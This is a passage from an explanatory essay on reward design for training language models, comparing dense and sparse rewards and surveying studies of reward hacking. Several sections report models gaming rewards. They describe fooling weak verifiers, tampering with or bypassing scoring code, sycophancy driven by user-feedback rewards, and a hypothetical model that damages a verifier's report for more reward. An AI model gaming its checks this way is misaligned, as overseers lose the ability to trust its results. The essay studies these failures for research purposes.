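The model receives this reward once, at the end of an attempt, but the reward is dense in the sense that it gives credit for partial success. Yang and colleagues wanted this because the model rarely solved the harder tasks completely, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have given an almost finished attempt the same score as one that achieved nothing.

They divide by 20 for every task, not by the task's own number of checks, so passing 10 checks out of 20 earns 0.5, while passing 2 out of 4 earns 0.1. They designed harder tasks to have more checks, so the number passed should roughly reflect how much work the model has done. But the median task has only 4 checks, so solving it completely earns only 0.2. The larger rewards give hard tasks more influence on training, but the model cannot act on the difference because it does not choose its tasks. Someone who read only the formula might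 still conclude that the designers prefer half-finished hard tasks to finished easy ones.

The model started reinforcement learning with a score of 49.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks not in its training data. Its best checkpoint solved 64.0%. On a harder set of 100 tasks, its score rose from 28.3% to 38.0%.

These results show that a model can learn well from a reward with a one-line formula, but not how much the partial credit helped. An earlier run with a reward of 1 or 0 reached only 47.2%, but it also used different tasks and a weaker starting model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched comparison. The learning algorithm also mattered. With the same reward and an algorithm that compares several attempts at each task, the model scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, whereas T1 reached 56.2% after 10.

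The formula means little without checks on the tasks. Yang and colleagues used a language model to audit the tasks and rejected those with hidden requirements, leaked tests, shortcuts to a solution or verifiers too weak to confirm that the work had been done. They relied mainly on this audit to prevent cheating. The verifier runs inside an environment that the model being trained controls, and nothing detects tampering while it runs.

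### Simple parts with unexpected effects

In T1, two sensible rules can also combine badly. If the verifier's report on the individual checks is missing or unreadable, the reward falls back to 1 for a solved task and 0 for an unsolved one. Yang and colleagues added this rule so that a solved task would never earn nothing. But a solved task with 4 checks normally earns 0.2, so it earns five times as much if the report is missing. A model that learned to damage the report after solving a short task would get more reward. Yang and colleagues record the cause of each missing report, which should help them notice such behaviour.

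In experiments with a smaller model, the reward for passing checks led to longer and longer attempts. Yang and colleagues tried several ways to control length, but when they added a length penalty to the reward, attempts grew past 50 turns without levelling off. They left length penalties out of the main run, where the average settled at about 21 turns. The penalty's purpose was easy to understand, but it did not have the intended effect.

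Partial credit can also change which policy is best. Suppose a task has ten checks. A cautious method always passes nine, and a risky method passes all ten 80% of the time and none otherwise. Under T1's formula, the cautious method earns 0.45 on average and the risky one earns 0.4. But if only a complete solution counts, the risky method is better because the cautious one never succeeds. So a reward can have a clear structure and still lack policy invariance.

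### Reward code written by language models

Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems from 2024 that Luan and colleagues cite, use language models to write rewards as programs. Text2Reward writes the code from a description of the task and the environment, and can revise it in response to people's comments on the agent's behaviour. Eureka has the model write several programs, trains an agent on each, and gives the model the results so that it can write better versions.

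For a robot opening a drawer, such a program might subtract the distance between the hand and the handle, add twice the distance the drawer has moved, and subtract a small penalty for jerky movements. A reader can tell what each term measures and can delete one to see what changes, which is harder to do with a neural network.

But the "twice" may have survived only because agents trained with it scored well. The search is the same trial and error that human designers use, but faster and with more candidates, so the final program could overfit in the same way. The rejected programs and their scores would help a reviewer judge this, but the reward doesn't include them.

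Luan and colleagues examined a simpler kind of reward, a table of a language model's scores for 9,954 Connect Four moves. Every entry was in the correct format, but only 80% of the scores pointed in the right direction. The model gave positive scores to 556 of the 3,444 avoidable tactical mistakes. Similarly, a reward program can run without errors and have clearly named terms but still reward the wrong thing.

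### Explanations as rewards

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, use two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, to divide a reward model's single score for an answer among the answer's tokens. Both methods hide different combinations of tokens and use the changes in the score to estimate how much each token contributed. The softmax function then turns these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the score.

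Without discounting, the shares add up to the original score, so dividing the score this way leaves every answer's return unchanged. Koo and colleagues prove more generally that rewards built from this family of explanations preserve the optimal policy.

The individual rewards can still mislead a reader. Suppose an answer has a score of 6, and its three tokens have estimated contributions of 2, 0 and −1. Their shares of the score are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so they get rewards of 5.06, 0.69 and 0.25. The last token made the answer worse but still gets a positive reward. If the score is −6 instead, the most helpful token gets the largest penalty. Even an accurate explanation shows only which words affected the score, not why.

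The effect on learning depended on how Koo and colleagues combined the methods. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, the original reward gave an average test score of 5.94, while SHAP and LIME alone gave 5.91 and 5.86. Combining the two with weights found by automatic search raised the score to 6.58, but adding a third source of token rewards lowered it to 5.74. As with the reward programs, the search found weights that worked, and a reader cannot tell from them what the designer wanted.

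### Combining structure with potentials

Defenders of structured rewards can reply that designers can have both structure and policy invariance. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate a potential from a reward machine. They treat the machine as a small task of its own, work out the best return available from each stage, and use the negative of that value as the potential. With γ at 0.9, the potential is −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end. The resulting rewards are as follows.

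| Event | Task reward | Shaping | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Picking up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving around with coffee | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delivering coffee | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Shaping adds the same 0.9 to every policy's total reward, so delivering the coffee is still best. A robot that wanders forever collects 0.9, and one that delivers the coffee on its tenth step collects 0.9 plus the 0.39 it would have earned without shaping. But a reviewer who saw only the summed reward, in which the robot earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration and nothing for picking up coffee, could easily think that the designer wanted the decorations broken.

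This shaping sped up ordinary learning in small grid worlds but did not help in environments with continuous movement. In one continuous environment, where agents had to learn ten tasks at once, it made every method worse.

The same approach could make a faulty preference tree less harmful. If the car earned 1 for reaching its goal and the tree supplied only the potential, any reward for facing away from the goal would cancel out by the end of the episode. The fault could still slow learning, but it could not make facing away the best policy.

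T1's reward would need a bigger change. Its partial credit depends on how an attempt ends, so it cannot be potential-based. Yang and colleagues could run the checks after every command and use the number that pass as a potential, setting it to zero at the end. The model would then earn reward for each new check it passed and lose all of that reward when the attempt ended, keeping only the reward for a complete solution. This would require running the verifier many times per attempt, and an algorithm that uses only the total reward for each attempt would again treat a half-finished task the same as an untouched one.

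All of these combinations need a separate task reward to protect. Terminal tasks have one because a verifier can check whether the whole task is solved, but medical answers scored by a rubric usually don't, because the rubric is the only statement of what the designer wants.

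## Whether dense rewards are exploited more than sparse ones

Partial credit gives a learner more ways to earn reward without finishing the job. A learner hacks a reward when it earns a lot of it in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim that each additional shaping component "introduces a new surface that the policy can potentially exploit", and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer "fewer degrees of freedom".

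If they are right, that is a strong argument for the outcome-only view. But the claim combines properties that can vary separately. A reward can have one term and arrive at every step, like the walking robot's reward for forward motion, or have ten terms and arrive once, at the end. Either kind can leave out something the designer cares about, and either can come from a written rule or a trained model.

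### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent learns from. Let J be a policy's expected return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

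J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, are an unhackable pair if no switch from one policy to another increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. The pair can still be unhackable if the proxy rates two policies equally when the designer would prefer one of them.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it never favours the wrong one, but the agent also learns nothing from it.

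Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable pairs exist if the agent can choose any policy, including those that act partly at random. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting for less. If two rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial, some small change in these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and an agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make that change. The result still holds if only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because the agent can still make small adjustments in every direction.

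One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The designer values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward leaves out the kitchen. This omission is harmless if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. To earn more proxy reward, it has to clean at least one more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, while neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1.

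This fails when the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though it cleans more.

If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it can go wrong even without randomness. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0.

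Skalse and colleagues also ask when a proxy is a safe simplification of the true reward. They allow a simplification to treat unequal policies as equal, but not to reverse a preference or to separate policies that are equal under the true reward. Suppose the designer values the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy values each at 1. This proxy is a simplification if the robot doesn't act at random. It stops being one if the kitchen is worth 3 to the designer, who would then prefer a clean kitchen to a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together. The proxy reverses that preference because it assigns 1 to the kitchen and 2 to the other two rooms. Once the robot can act at random, only trivial simplifications remain.

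The proof does not depend on how many terms a reward has or how often it arrives. A reward of one for opening the lock and zero otherwise is unhackable only if the designer cares about nothing else. If the agent could force the lock and the designer would mind the damage, that reward is hackable, even though it is easy to read. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if we treat it as a proxy for people's broader values. Potential-based shaping can make a reward very dense without making it any more hackable, because the shaped reward is equivalent to the task reward for a given starting state.

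The definition is very strict, though. With γ at 0.9, a flat bonus of 0.1 for each correct press on the lock doesn't change the best policy. But an agent that loops forever has a return of about 0.94, while one that makes ten wrong presses at the first position and then opens the lock has a return of 0.36. The combined reward therefore ranks looping above opening the lock late, so it is hackable under this definition, even though a well-trained agent would do neither.

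Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. An agent would never find some of the policies that make a reward hackable. For example, they say an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The theorem therefore shows that sparseness cannot guarantee safety, but not whether sparse rewards fail less often in practice.

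### Wrong weights and wrong measures

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) was an early attempt to study this systematically and is now mainly of historical interest. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses and an Atari game, then trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

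In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge their car onto the motorway, but agents with large networks stopped it on the slip road, because merging slowed down the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Stopping the car raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

Four of the nine rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights. Only one of these led to worse behaviour as networks grew, although another did so with longer training. The other five measured something different from what the designer wanted, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment, and four of these led to worse behaviour. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, and Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves and didn't vary how often rewards arrived. Still, their results suggest that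 what a reward measures matters more than the exact weights of its terms.

### Step scores that add up

Some of the best evidence that density causes exploitation comes from process rewards for language models. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on people's judgements of individual steps in mathematical reasoning, then used its scores to train other models. When they used the usual method, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, training collapsed almost at once. The models learned to write promising preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem.

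Suppose a model writes three planning steps and three solution steps, and gets the answer wrong. The reward model gives the planning steps high scores but penalizes the errors in the solution.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Planning 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Planning 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Solution 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
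| Solution 2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Solution 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, training makes the planning more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. Padding also increases the reward, because ten planning steps that each score 0.8 would add up to 8.

Cheng and colleagues instead credit every step up to the worst one with the worst score, and give later steps no credit. Training then discourages the whole failed attempt up to its worst step, much as a penalty for the wrong answer would. Extra planning steps no longer increase the reward. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the worst score by giving low scores much more weight.

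With this change, models trained on process rewards did about as well as models rewarded for correct final answers, in only 30% as many training steps. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by also checking the final answer for 10% of the training data. It solved 82.5% of the problems in AMC23, a set of competition questions.

The reward model produced equally dense scores in both cases, so density alone cannot explain the collapse. The problem resembles the flat bonus on the lock, where the agent could keep collecting credit for progress without finishing. A single reward at the end would have prevented this particular exploit, since the agent would have had no intermediate rewards to accumulate.

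A final check can also fail. Cheng and colleagues found that their verifier sometimes accepted long, highly repetitive answers, and that training on these could collapse within five updates. Taking the minimum also left loopholes, and they had to deal with models that wrote only one step or none.

### Two extra rewards at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

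For example, suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward averages 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, the frank answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

This supports the claim that an added reward term can create something new to exploit. It is weak evidence against dense rewards, because thumbs ratings apply to a whole answer, not to its individual steps. The problem was that the ratings measured whether an answer pleased the user, not whether it was good for them. OpenAI called its assessment early, and the update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much the extra reward contributed.

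After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problems that didn't.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused some of the model's answers as training examples. It later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

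Here, too, an added reward caused the problem. But someone told that it rewarded playful, nerdy answers would have had no reason to expect goblins. The exploitable part was the reward's unintended preference for certain words, and a sparse reward can just as easily have such a preference.

### A check of the last two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a reward that was about as sparse as possible. A small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to some rules. A program gave a reward of 1 or 0 based only on the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier part was wrong, so the model could earn full reward by copying the hint.

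After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, and only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues made this failure easy by planting the hint and by preparing the model for reinforcement learning on examples, 30% of which were answers that fooled the verifier. Their experiment therefore shows that a sparse reward can fail almost completely, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

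In their analysis, reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the average reward goes up, but correct answers fall from 30% to 28%.

They identify two reasons for q to grow. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts take up part of every training update, and that part grows as they become more common. Changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones may also increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and stop the errors from spreading.

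In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on how common the errors were at the start. When they made up 10% of accepted answers, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. More logging would not have helped, because no program given only this record can reliably tell the difference. But a person who reads the verifier's code can see that it ignores most of the digits, which is an advantage of simple written rules even when they are wrong.

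To repair the training, Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers by checking every digit. They then compute an adjustment that makes the errors found in the audits less likely, remove any part of it that would change the acceptance rate, and apply the rest to each update. If the acceptance rate is unaffected, a fall in accepted errors must come with an equal rise in correct answers.

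With this correction, 97.2% of test answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when only a quarter were audited. The reward was still a single pass-or-fail check. The audits added the information the check had left out, which suggests that the omission caused the failure. Audits need a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for strings of digits and much harder for medical advice.

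### Tests that a model can get around

The two-digit check is artificial, but similar failures occur with more realistic tests. Moya and colleagues cite work by Helff and colleagues on puzzles in which a model sees labelled examples and has to infer the rule behind them. Models trained with a pass-or-fail reward often listed the label of each example instead of inferring the rule. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only whether the labels were right.

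Models can also interfere with the test itself. In 2025, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models had overridden or bypassed the code that scored their work. The same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learn to hack rewards can become misaligned more broadly. A pass-or-fail score does not protect against tampering with the test, and may encourage it, since one successful trick earns the whole reward.

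Sometimes a designer has to add a term to a sparse reward to keep models from exploiting it. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model earned a reward of 1 if its output contained a target sequence anywhere. A model could improve its chances by rambling, so the experiment included a length penalty. Such a penalty could still have side effects, as the one in the T1 experiments did.

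Yang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards can also let a model reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which is an exploit if the designer cares about the reasoning.

### Comparing sparse and dense rewards directly

To isolate the effect of density, researchers need to train the same model on the same task, once with a dense reward and once with a sparse one. Few studies do this, and their results differ.

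*ACE-SQL* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against dense rewards. Its system turns questions into database queries, using a retriever to select the relevant columns and another part to write the query. The sparse reward gave the retriever credit only for selecting exactly the right columns. The dense reward also gave partial credit, based on how many useful columns the retriever found and how many irrelevant ones it included.

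The retriever improved by 2.7 points with the sparse reward and by 0.8 with the dense one. Training with the dense reward also made the whole system 1.5 points worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Both rewards were computed from written rules, so a learned judge did not cause this failure.

*ACE-SQL* suggests that the retriever may have exploited the partial credit by settling for plausible but incomplete selections. If a query needs four columns, finding three can earn a lot of reward even though the query will fail. It also suggests that the dense reward may instead have made the retriever's updates larger and more frequent, which interfered with the query-writing part being trained alongside it. The results don't show how much each explanation contributed.

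*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares giving a model credit for each coding test it passes with giving it credit only for passing them all. With per-test credit, the model began to hack slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it ended up hacking about as much.

*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse rule, a dense rule and a learned judge for training a model that generates videos of a ball moving through a maze. The sparse rule gave a reward only if the ball followed the best path exactly. The dense rule added credit for the share of the path that the ball completed before its first mistake. The judge was a vision-language model that assessed whether the video solved the maze. The table shows how often the ball followed the best path exactly after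 each kind of training.

| Reward | Exact solutions |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 33.3% |
| Learned judge | 11.1% |
| Sparse rule | 58.3% |
| Dense rule | 61.1% |

The learned judge made the model much worse than it had been at the start. The model produced videos in which the ball moved smoothly along the wrong path, and the judge gave them high scores. In one case, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with obvious glitches and reported none.

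Liu and colleagues say that the sparse reward gave only limited improvement, but its score was very close to the dense reward's. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had 72 mazes, in which case the two scores differ by only two mazes. That gap is too small to show that density helped, but there is no sign that it hurt.

The full version of the dense reward also guarded against a more inventive exploit. A model that controls every frame of a video can remove a wall instead of going around it. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for keeping the maze unchanged. The full reward was

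R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × partial path + 0.2 × unchanged maze

where each part runs from 0 to 1. For most kinds of maze, the mazes stayed as intact as before or became more so. In puzzles where the ball had to push boxes, however, the score for an unchanged maze fell from 94.1% to 73.0%.

The reward weights help explain how this could happen during training. The fall lowered the reward by about 0.04. Over the same training, exact solutions to these puzzles rose from 4.2% to 30.6% and the partial-path score rose from 44.3% to 46.9%, which together added about 0.09, so the total reward went up even though the mazes deteriorated. Liu and colleagues say this needs further investigation, and the changes to the maze may not have helped the model solve the puzzles. But a term meant to protect something the designer values can fail if gains on other terms outweigh it.

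### Density, omission or a learned judge

The evidence suggests that agents exploit rewards mainly because of what the rewards leave out, rather than how often they arrive. This claim could become true by definition, because any reward that an agent hacks must have left something out. A fairer test is to supply the missing information without changing how often the reward arrives. Full audits did this in the digit task and raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%. In theory, too, a reward that leaves out something the designer values is hackable however sparse it is.

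Learned judges are the next most likely cause of exploitation. They also leave things out, but nobody has a list of what is missing, and a model in training can find the gaps by trial and error. In the maze experiment, replacing the judge with a sparse written rule raised exact solutions from 11.1% to 58.3%. The evidence of the same problem in creative writing is weaker. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with rubric scores, and fell to 7.52 with a method that compared answers in pairs and gradually changed the training material.

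The maze result comes from one fairly small judge, and a stronger one might have detected the wrong paths. But the rubric experiments showed that strong judges don't remove the problem entirely.

Of the possible causes of exploitation, density itself has the least evidence behind it. Only the database experiment found that a dense rule did worse than a sparse one, and that result has two possible explanations. Process rewards caused a collapse, but changing how the algorithm combined the scores largely fixed it. Dense rewards seem most dangerous when an agent can keep collecting partial credit without finishing the task, or when partial success earns a lot of reward but is worth little to the designer. A reader can find both problems in a written rule by working out what an agent could earn by stopping short or repeating itself.

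Further direct comparisons could change this conclusion. Existing comparisons cover a handful of tasks, and only some measure hacking separately from performance. Researchers may also choose dense rewards for harder tasks, where success is more difficult to specify, which would make dense rewards look more exploitable than they are.

The survey's claim is still a useful warning, because every new term has its own omissions and can weaken existing ones. But a new term can also remove an exploit, as a length penalty or a reward for leaving the maze intact can. The number of terms is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a reward is. A reviewer will learn more by asking how a model could raise each term without doing what the designer wanted, and whether any other term would offset the gain.

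## Whether trained language models still need dense rewards

Much of the argument for dense rewards is that an agent searching at random, like the one pressing the lock's buttons, takes a long time to find a reward. But a pretrained language model can often already solve a problem on some of its attempts. If it succeeds often enough, it may be able to learn from a reward for the right answer alone.

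### Learning from a group of answers

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a verifier gives each one a reward r, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

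A = (r − average) / standard deviation

A is the answer's advantage, and the standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the correct lines before it get the same negative advantage.

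If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight are right. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The table shows this chance for groups of three sizes.

| p | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
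|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The bottom row matters little, because the model has almost nothing left to learn there. A sparse reward works poorly in the top rows. On the lock, a group of eight ten-press attempts would include both successes and failures less than 1% of the time if the agent pressed at random, but about 97% of the time if it started out pressing the right button 90% of the time.

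### DeepSeek-R1's reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a simple reward can substantially improve a capable starting model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without the usual stage of fine-tuning on examples.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes the reward as the sum of two equally weighted, rule-based parts. One checked whether the answer was correct, by comparing it with the known solution or running the code on test cases. The other checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen that models could hack them in large-scale training. Retraining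 the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process.

At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On a question that a model gets right 15.6% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 answers include both right and wrong ones, so the starting model was already well within the range where GRPO works. The result doesn't show how well a dense reward would have done with the same amount of compute.

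The reward also didn't cover readability, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. It also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety on general questions, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. So rule-based rewards were enough where a program could check the answer and the reasoning didn't need to be readable.

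### Why a good start helps

Theory gives a reason to expect this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that has a fixed set of recorded attempts and knows only the total reward of each. It can estimate a reward for every step by finding step rewards whose sums best match the totals. When it uses these estimates to predict a policy's return, its error is, up to a constant, at most

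H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / D)

where H is the number of steps, D is the number of attempts, M is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often that happened in the data.

If C is small, learning from totals alone takes at most a polynomial factor in H more data than learning from the reward of every step. But C can grow exponentially with the number of steps when the data comes from random search. On the lock, a perfect agent always presses the right button at the tenth position on its tenth press. An agent that presses at random does so once in 1,024 attempts, so C is 1,024, and it doubles with each extra position. If the data comes from an agent that presses the right button 90% of the time, C is only about 2.9.

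The theorem assumes somebody has already collected the data. For agents that have to collect their own data, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more experience than learning from a reward at each step. A pretrained model avoids this only on tasks where some of its early attempts are already nearly right.

### Behaviour that the starting model rarely shows

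Some researchers conclude that this kind of training can only bring out what a model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models beat their starting models when each had one attempt per problem, but the starting models solved more problems when both had many attempts. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the debate unresolved and suggests that training may add new abilities near the edge of what the model can already do.

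*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* argues that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a single AIME problem, which was to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy an equation. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer, 117, and 0 for anything else.

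For the dense reward, a larger language model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The answer 118, which results from counting one pair twice, earned 0.6. Solutions lost 0.3 for repeating steps without making progress and 0.5 for not presenting a final answer in the required form. The researchers also trained two altered starting models, one to give the right answer more often and one to avoid it. The table shows how often each model solved the problem.

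| Starting model | Before | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The dense reward made a very large difference to the unaltered model and almost none to the model with a better start. The model that had learned to avoid the answer never solved the problem, even with the dense reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, which the rule gives for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118.

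In a simpler task, models had to produce a particular film quotation, and the dense reward measured how closely their spelling matched it. A model that started with a 0.5% success rate reached 10% with the sparse reward and 49% with the dense one. A larger model that never produced the quotation at the start failed with both rewards. Another model started at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward alone. The maths model started at almost the same rate but stalled, so the starting success rate doesn't fully predict whether a sparse reward will work.

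This is good evidence that a dense reward can get a model past a bottleneck, but the maths result comes from one problem, which the researchers used for both training and testing. They also knew the solution when they wrote the milestones. Someone who reads the reward needs to know the solution too, to understand why a wrong answer gets a reward of 0.6.

### Counting the cost of detail

Producing a dense reward can take more computation than training on it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took this into account in 1,668 training runs on six small models. Its main dense reward cuts each answer at five points and has the model finish it four times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimates the chance of success at that point, and each part of the answer earns the amount by which it raises that estimate. If one of the four endings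 is correct from the cut before a part, and three of the four are correct from the cut after it, that part earns 0.5.

Such a reward needs no judge to decide what a good step looks like. But if the cuts are evenly spaced, the extra endings add up to about ten full answers for each one the model trains on. In the experiments, these endings made up 91% of all the tokens generated. With the same number of tokens, the dense reward allowed 50 updates to the model, while ordinary GRPO allowed 584.

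After the same number of updates, the model trained with the dense reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. When Singh and colleagues instead gave both methods the same amount of compute, ordinary GRPO was more accurate. The table shows differences from ordinary GRPO, in percentage points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
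|---|---|---|
| Dense reward, four endings per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| Dense reward, two endings per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Dense reward, one ending per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Sparse reward, chosen questions | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Singh and colleagues also trained models with four versions of the dense reward, each for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use up its tokens. All four did worse than ordinary GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

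The last row of the table shows a different use of compute. Before each update, a small predictor estimated how likely the model was to solve each of 24 questions. The model then trained on the six with estimates closest to one half, plus two chosen at random. This improved two of the six models in the main comparison, by 1.7 and 0.8 points with the same number of tokens. The gain came mostly from faster early learning. On the model that gained 1.7 points, doubling the learning rate helped about as much, and most of the lead disappeared when training lasted twice as long.

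These results are strong evidence that step-by-step credit isn't worth the compute on questions of moderate difficulty, but they provide little evidence about questions that a model never solves. Every extra ending for those questions would probably be wrong as well, so the model would also learn nothing from this particular dense reward.

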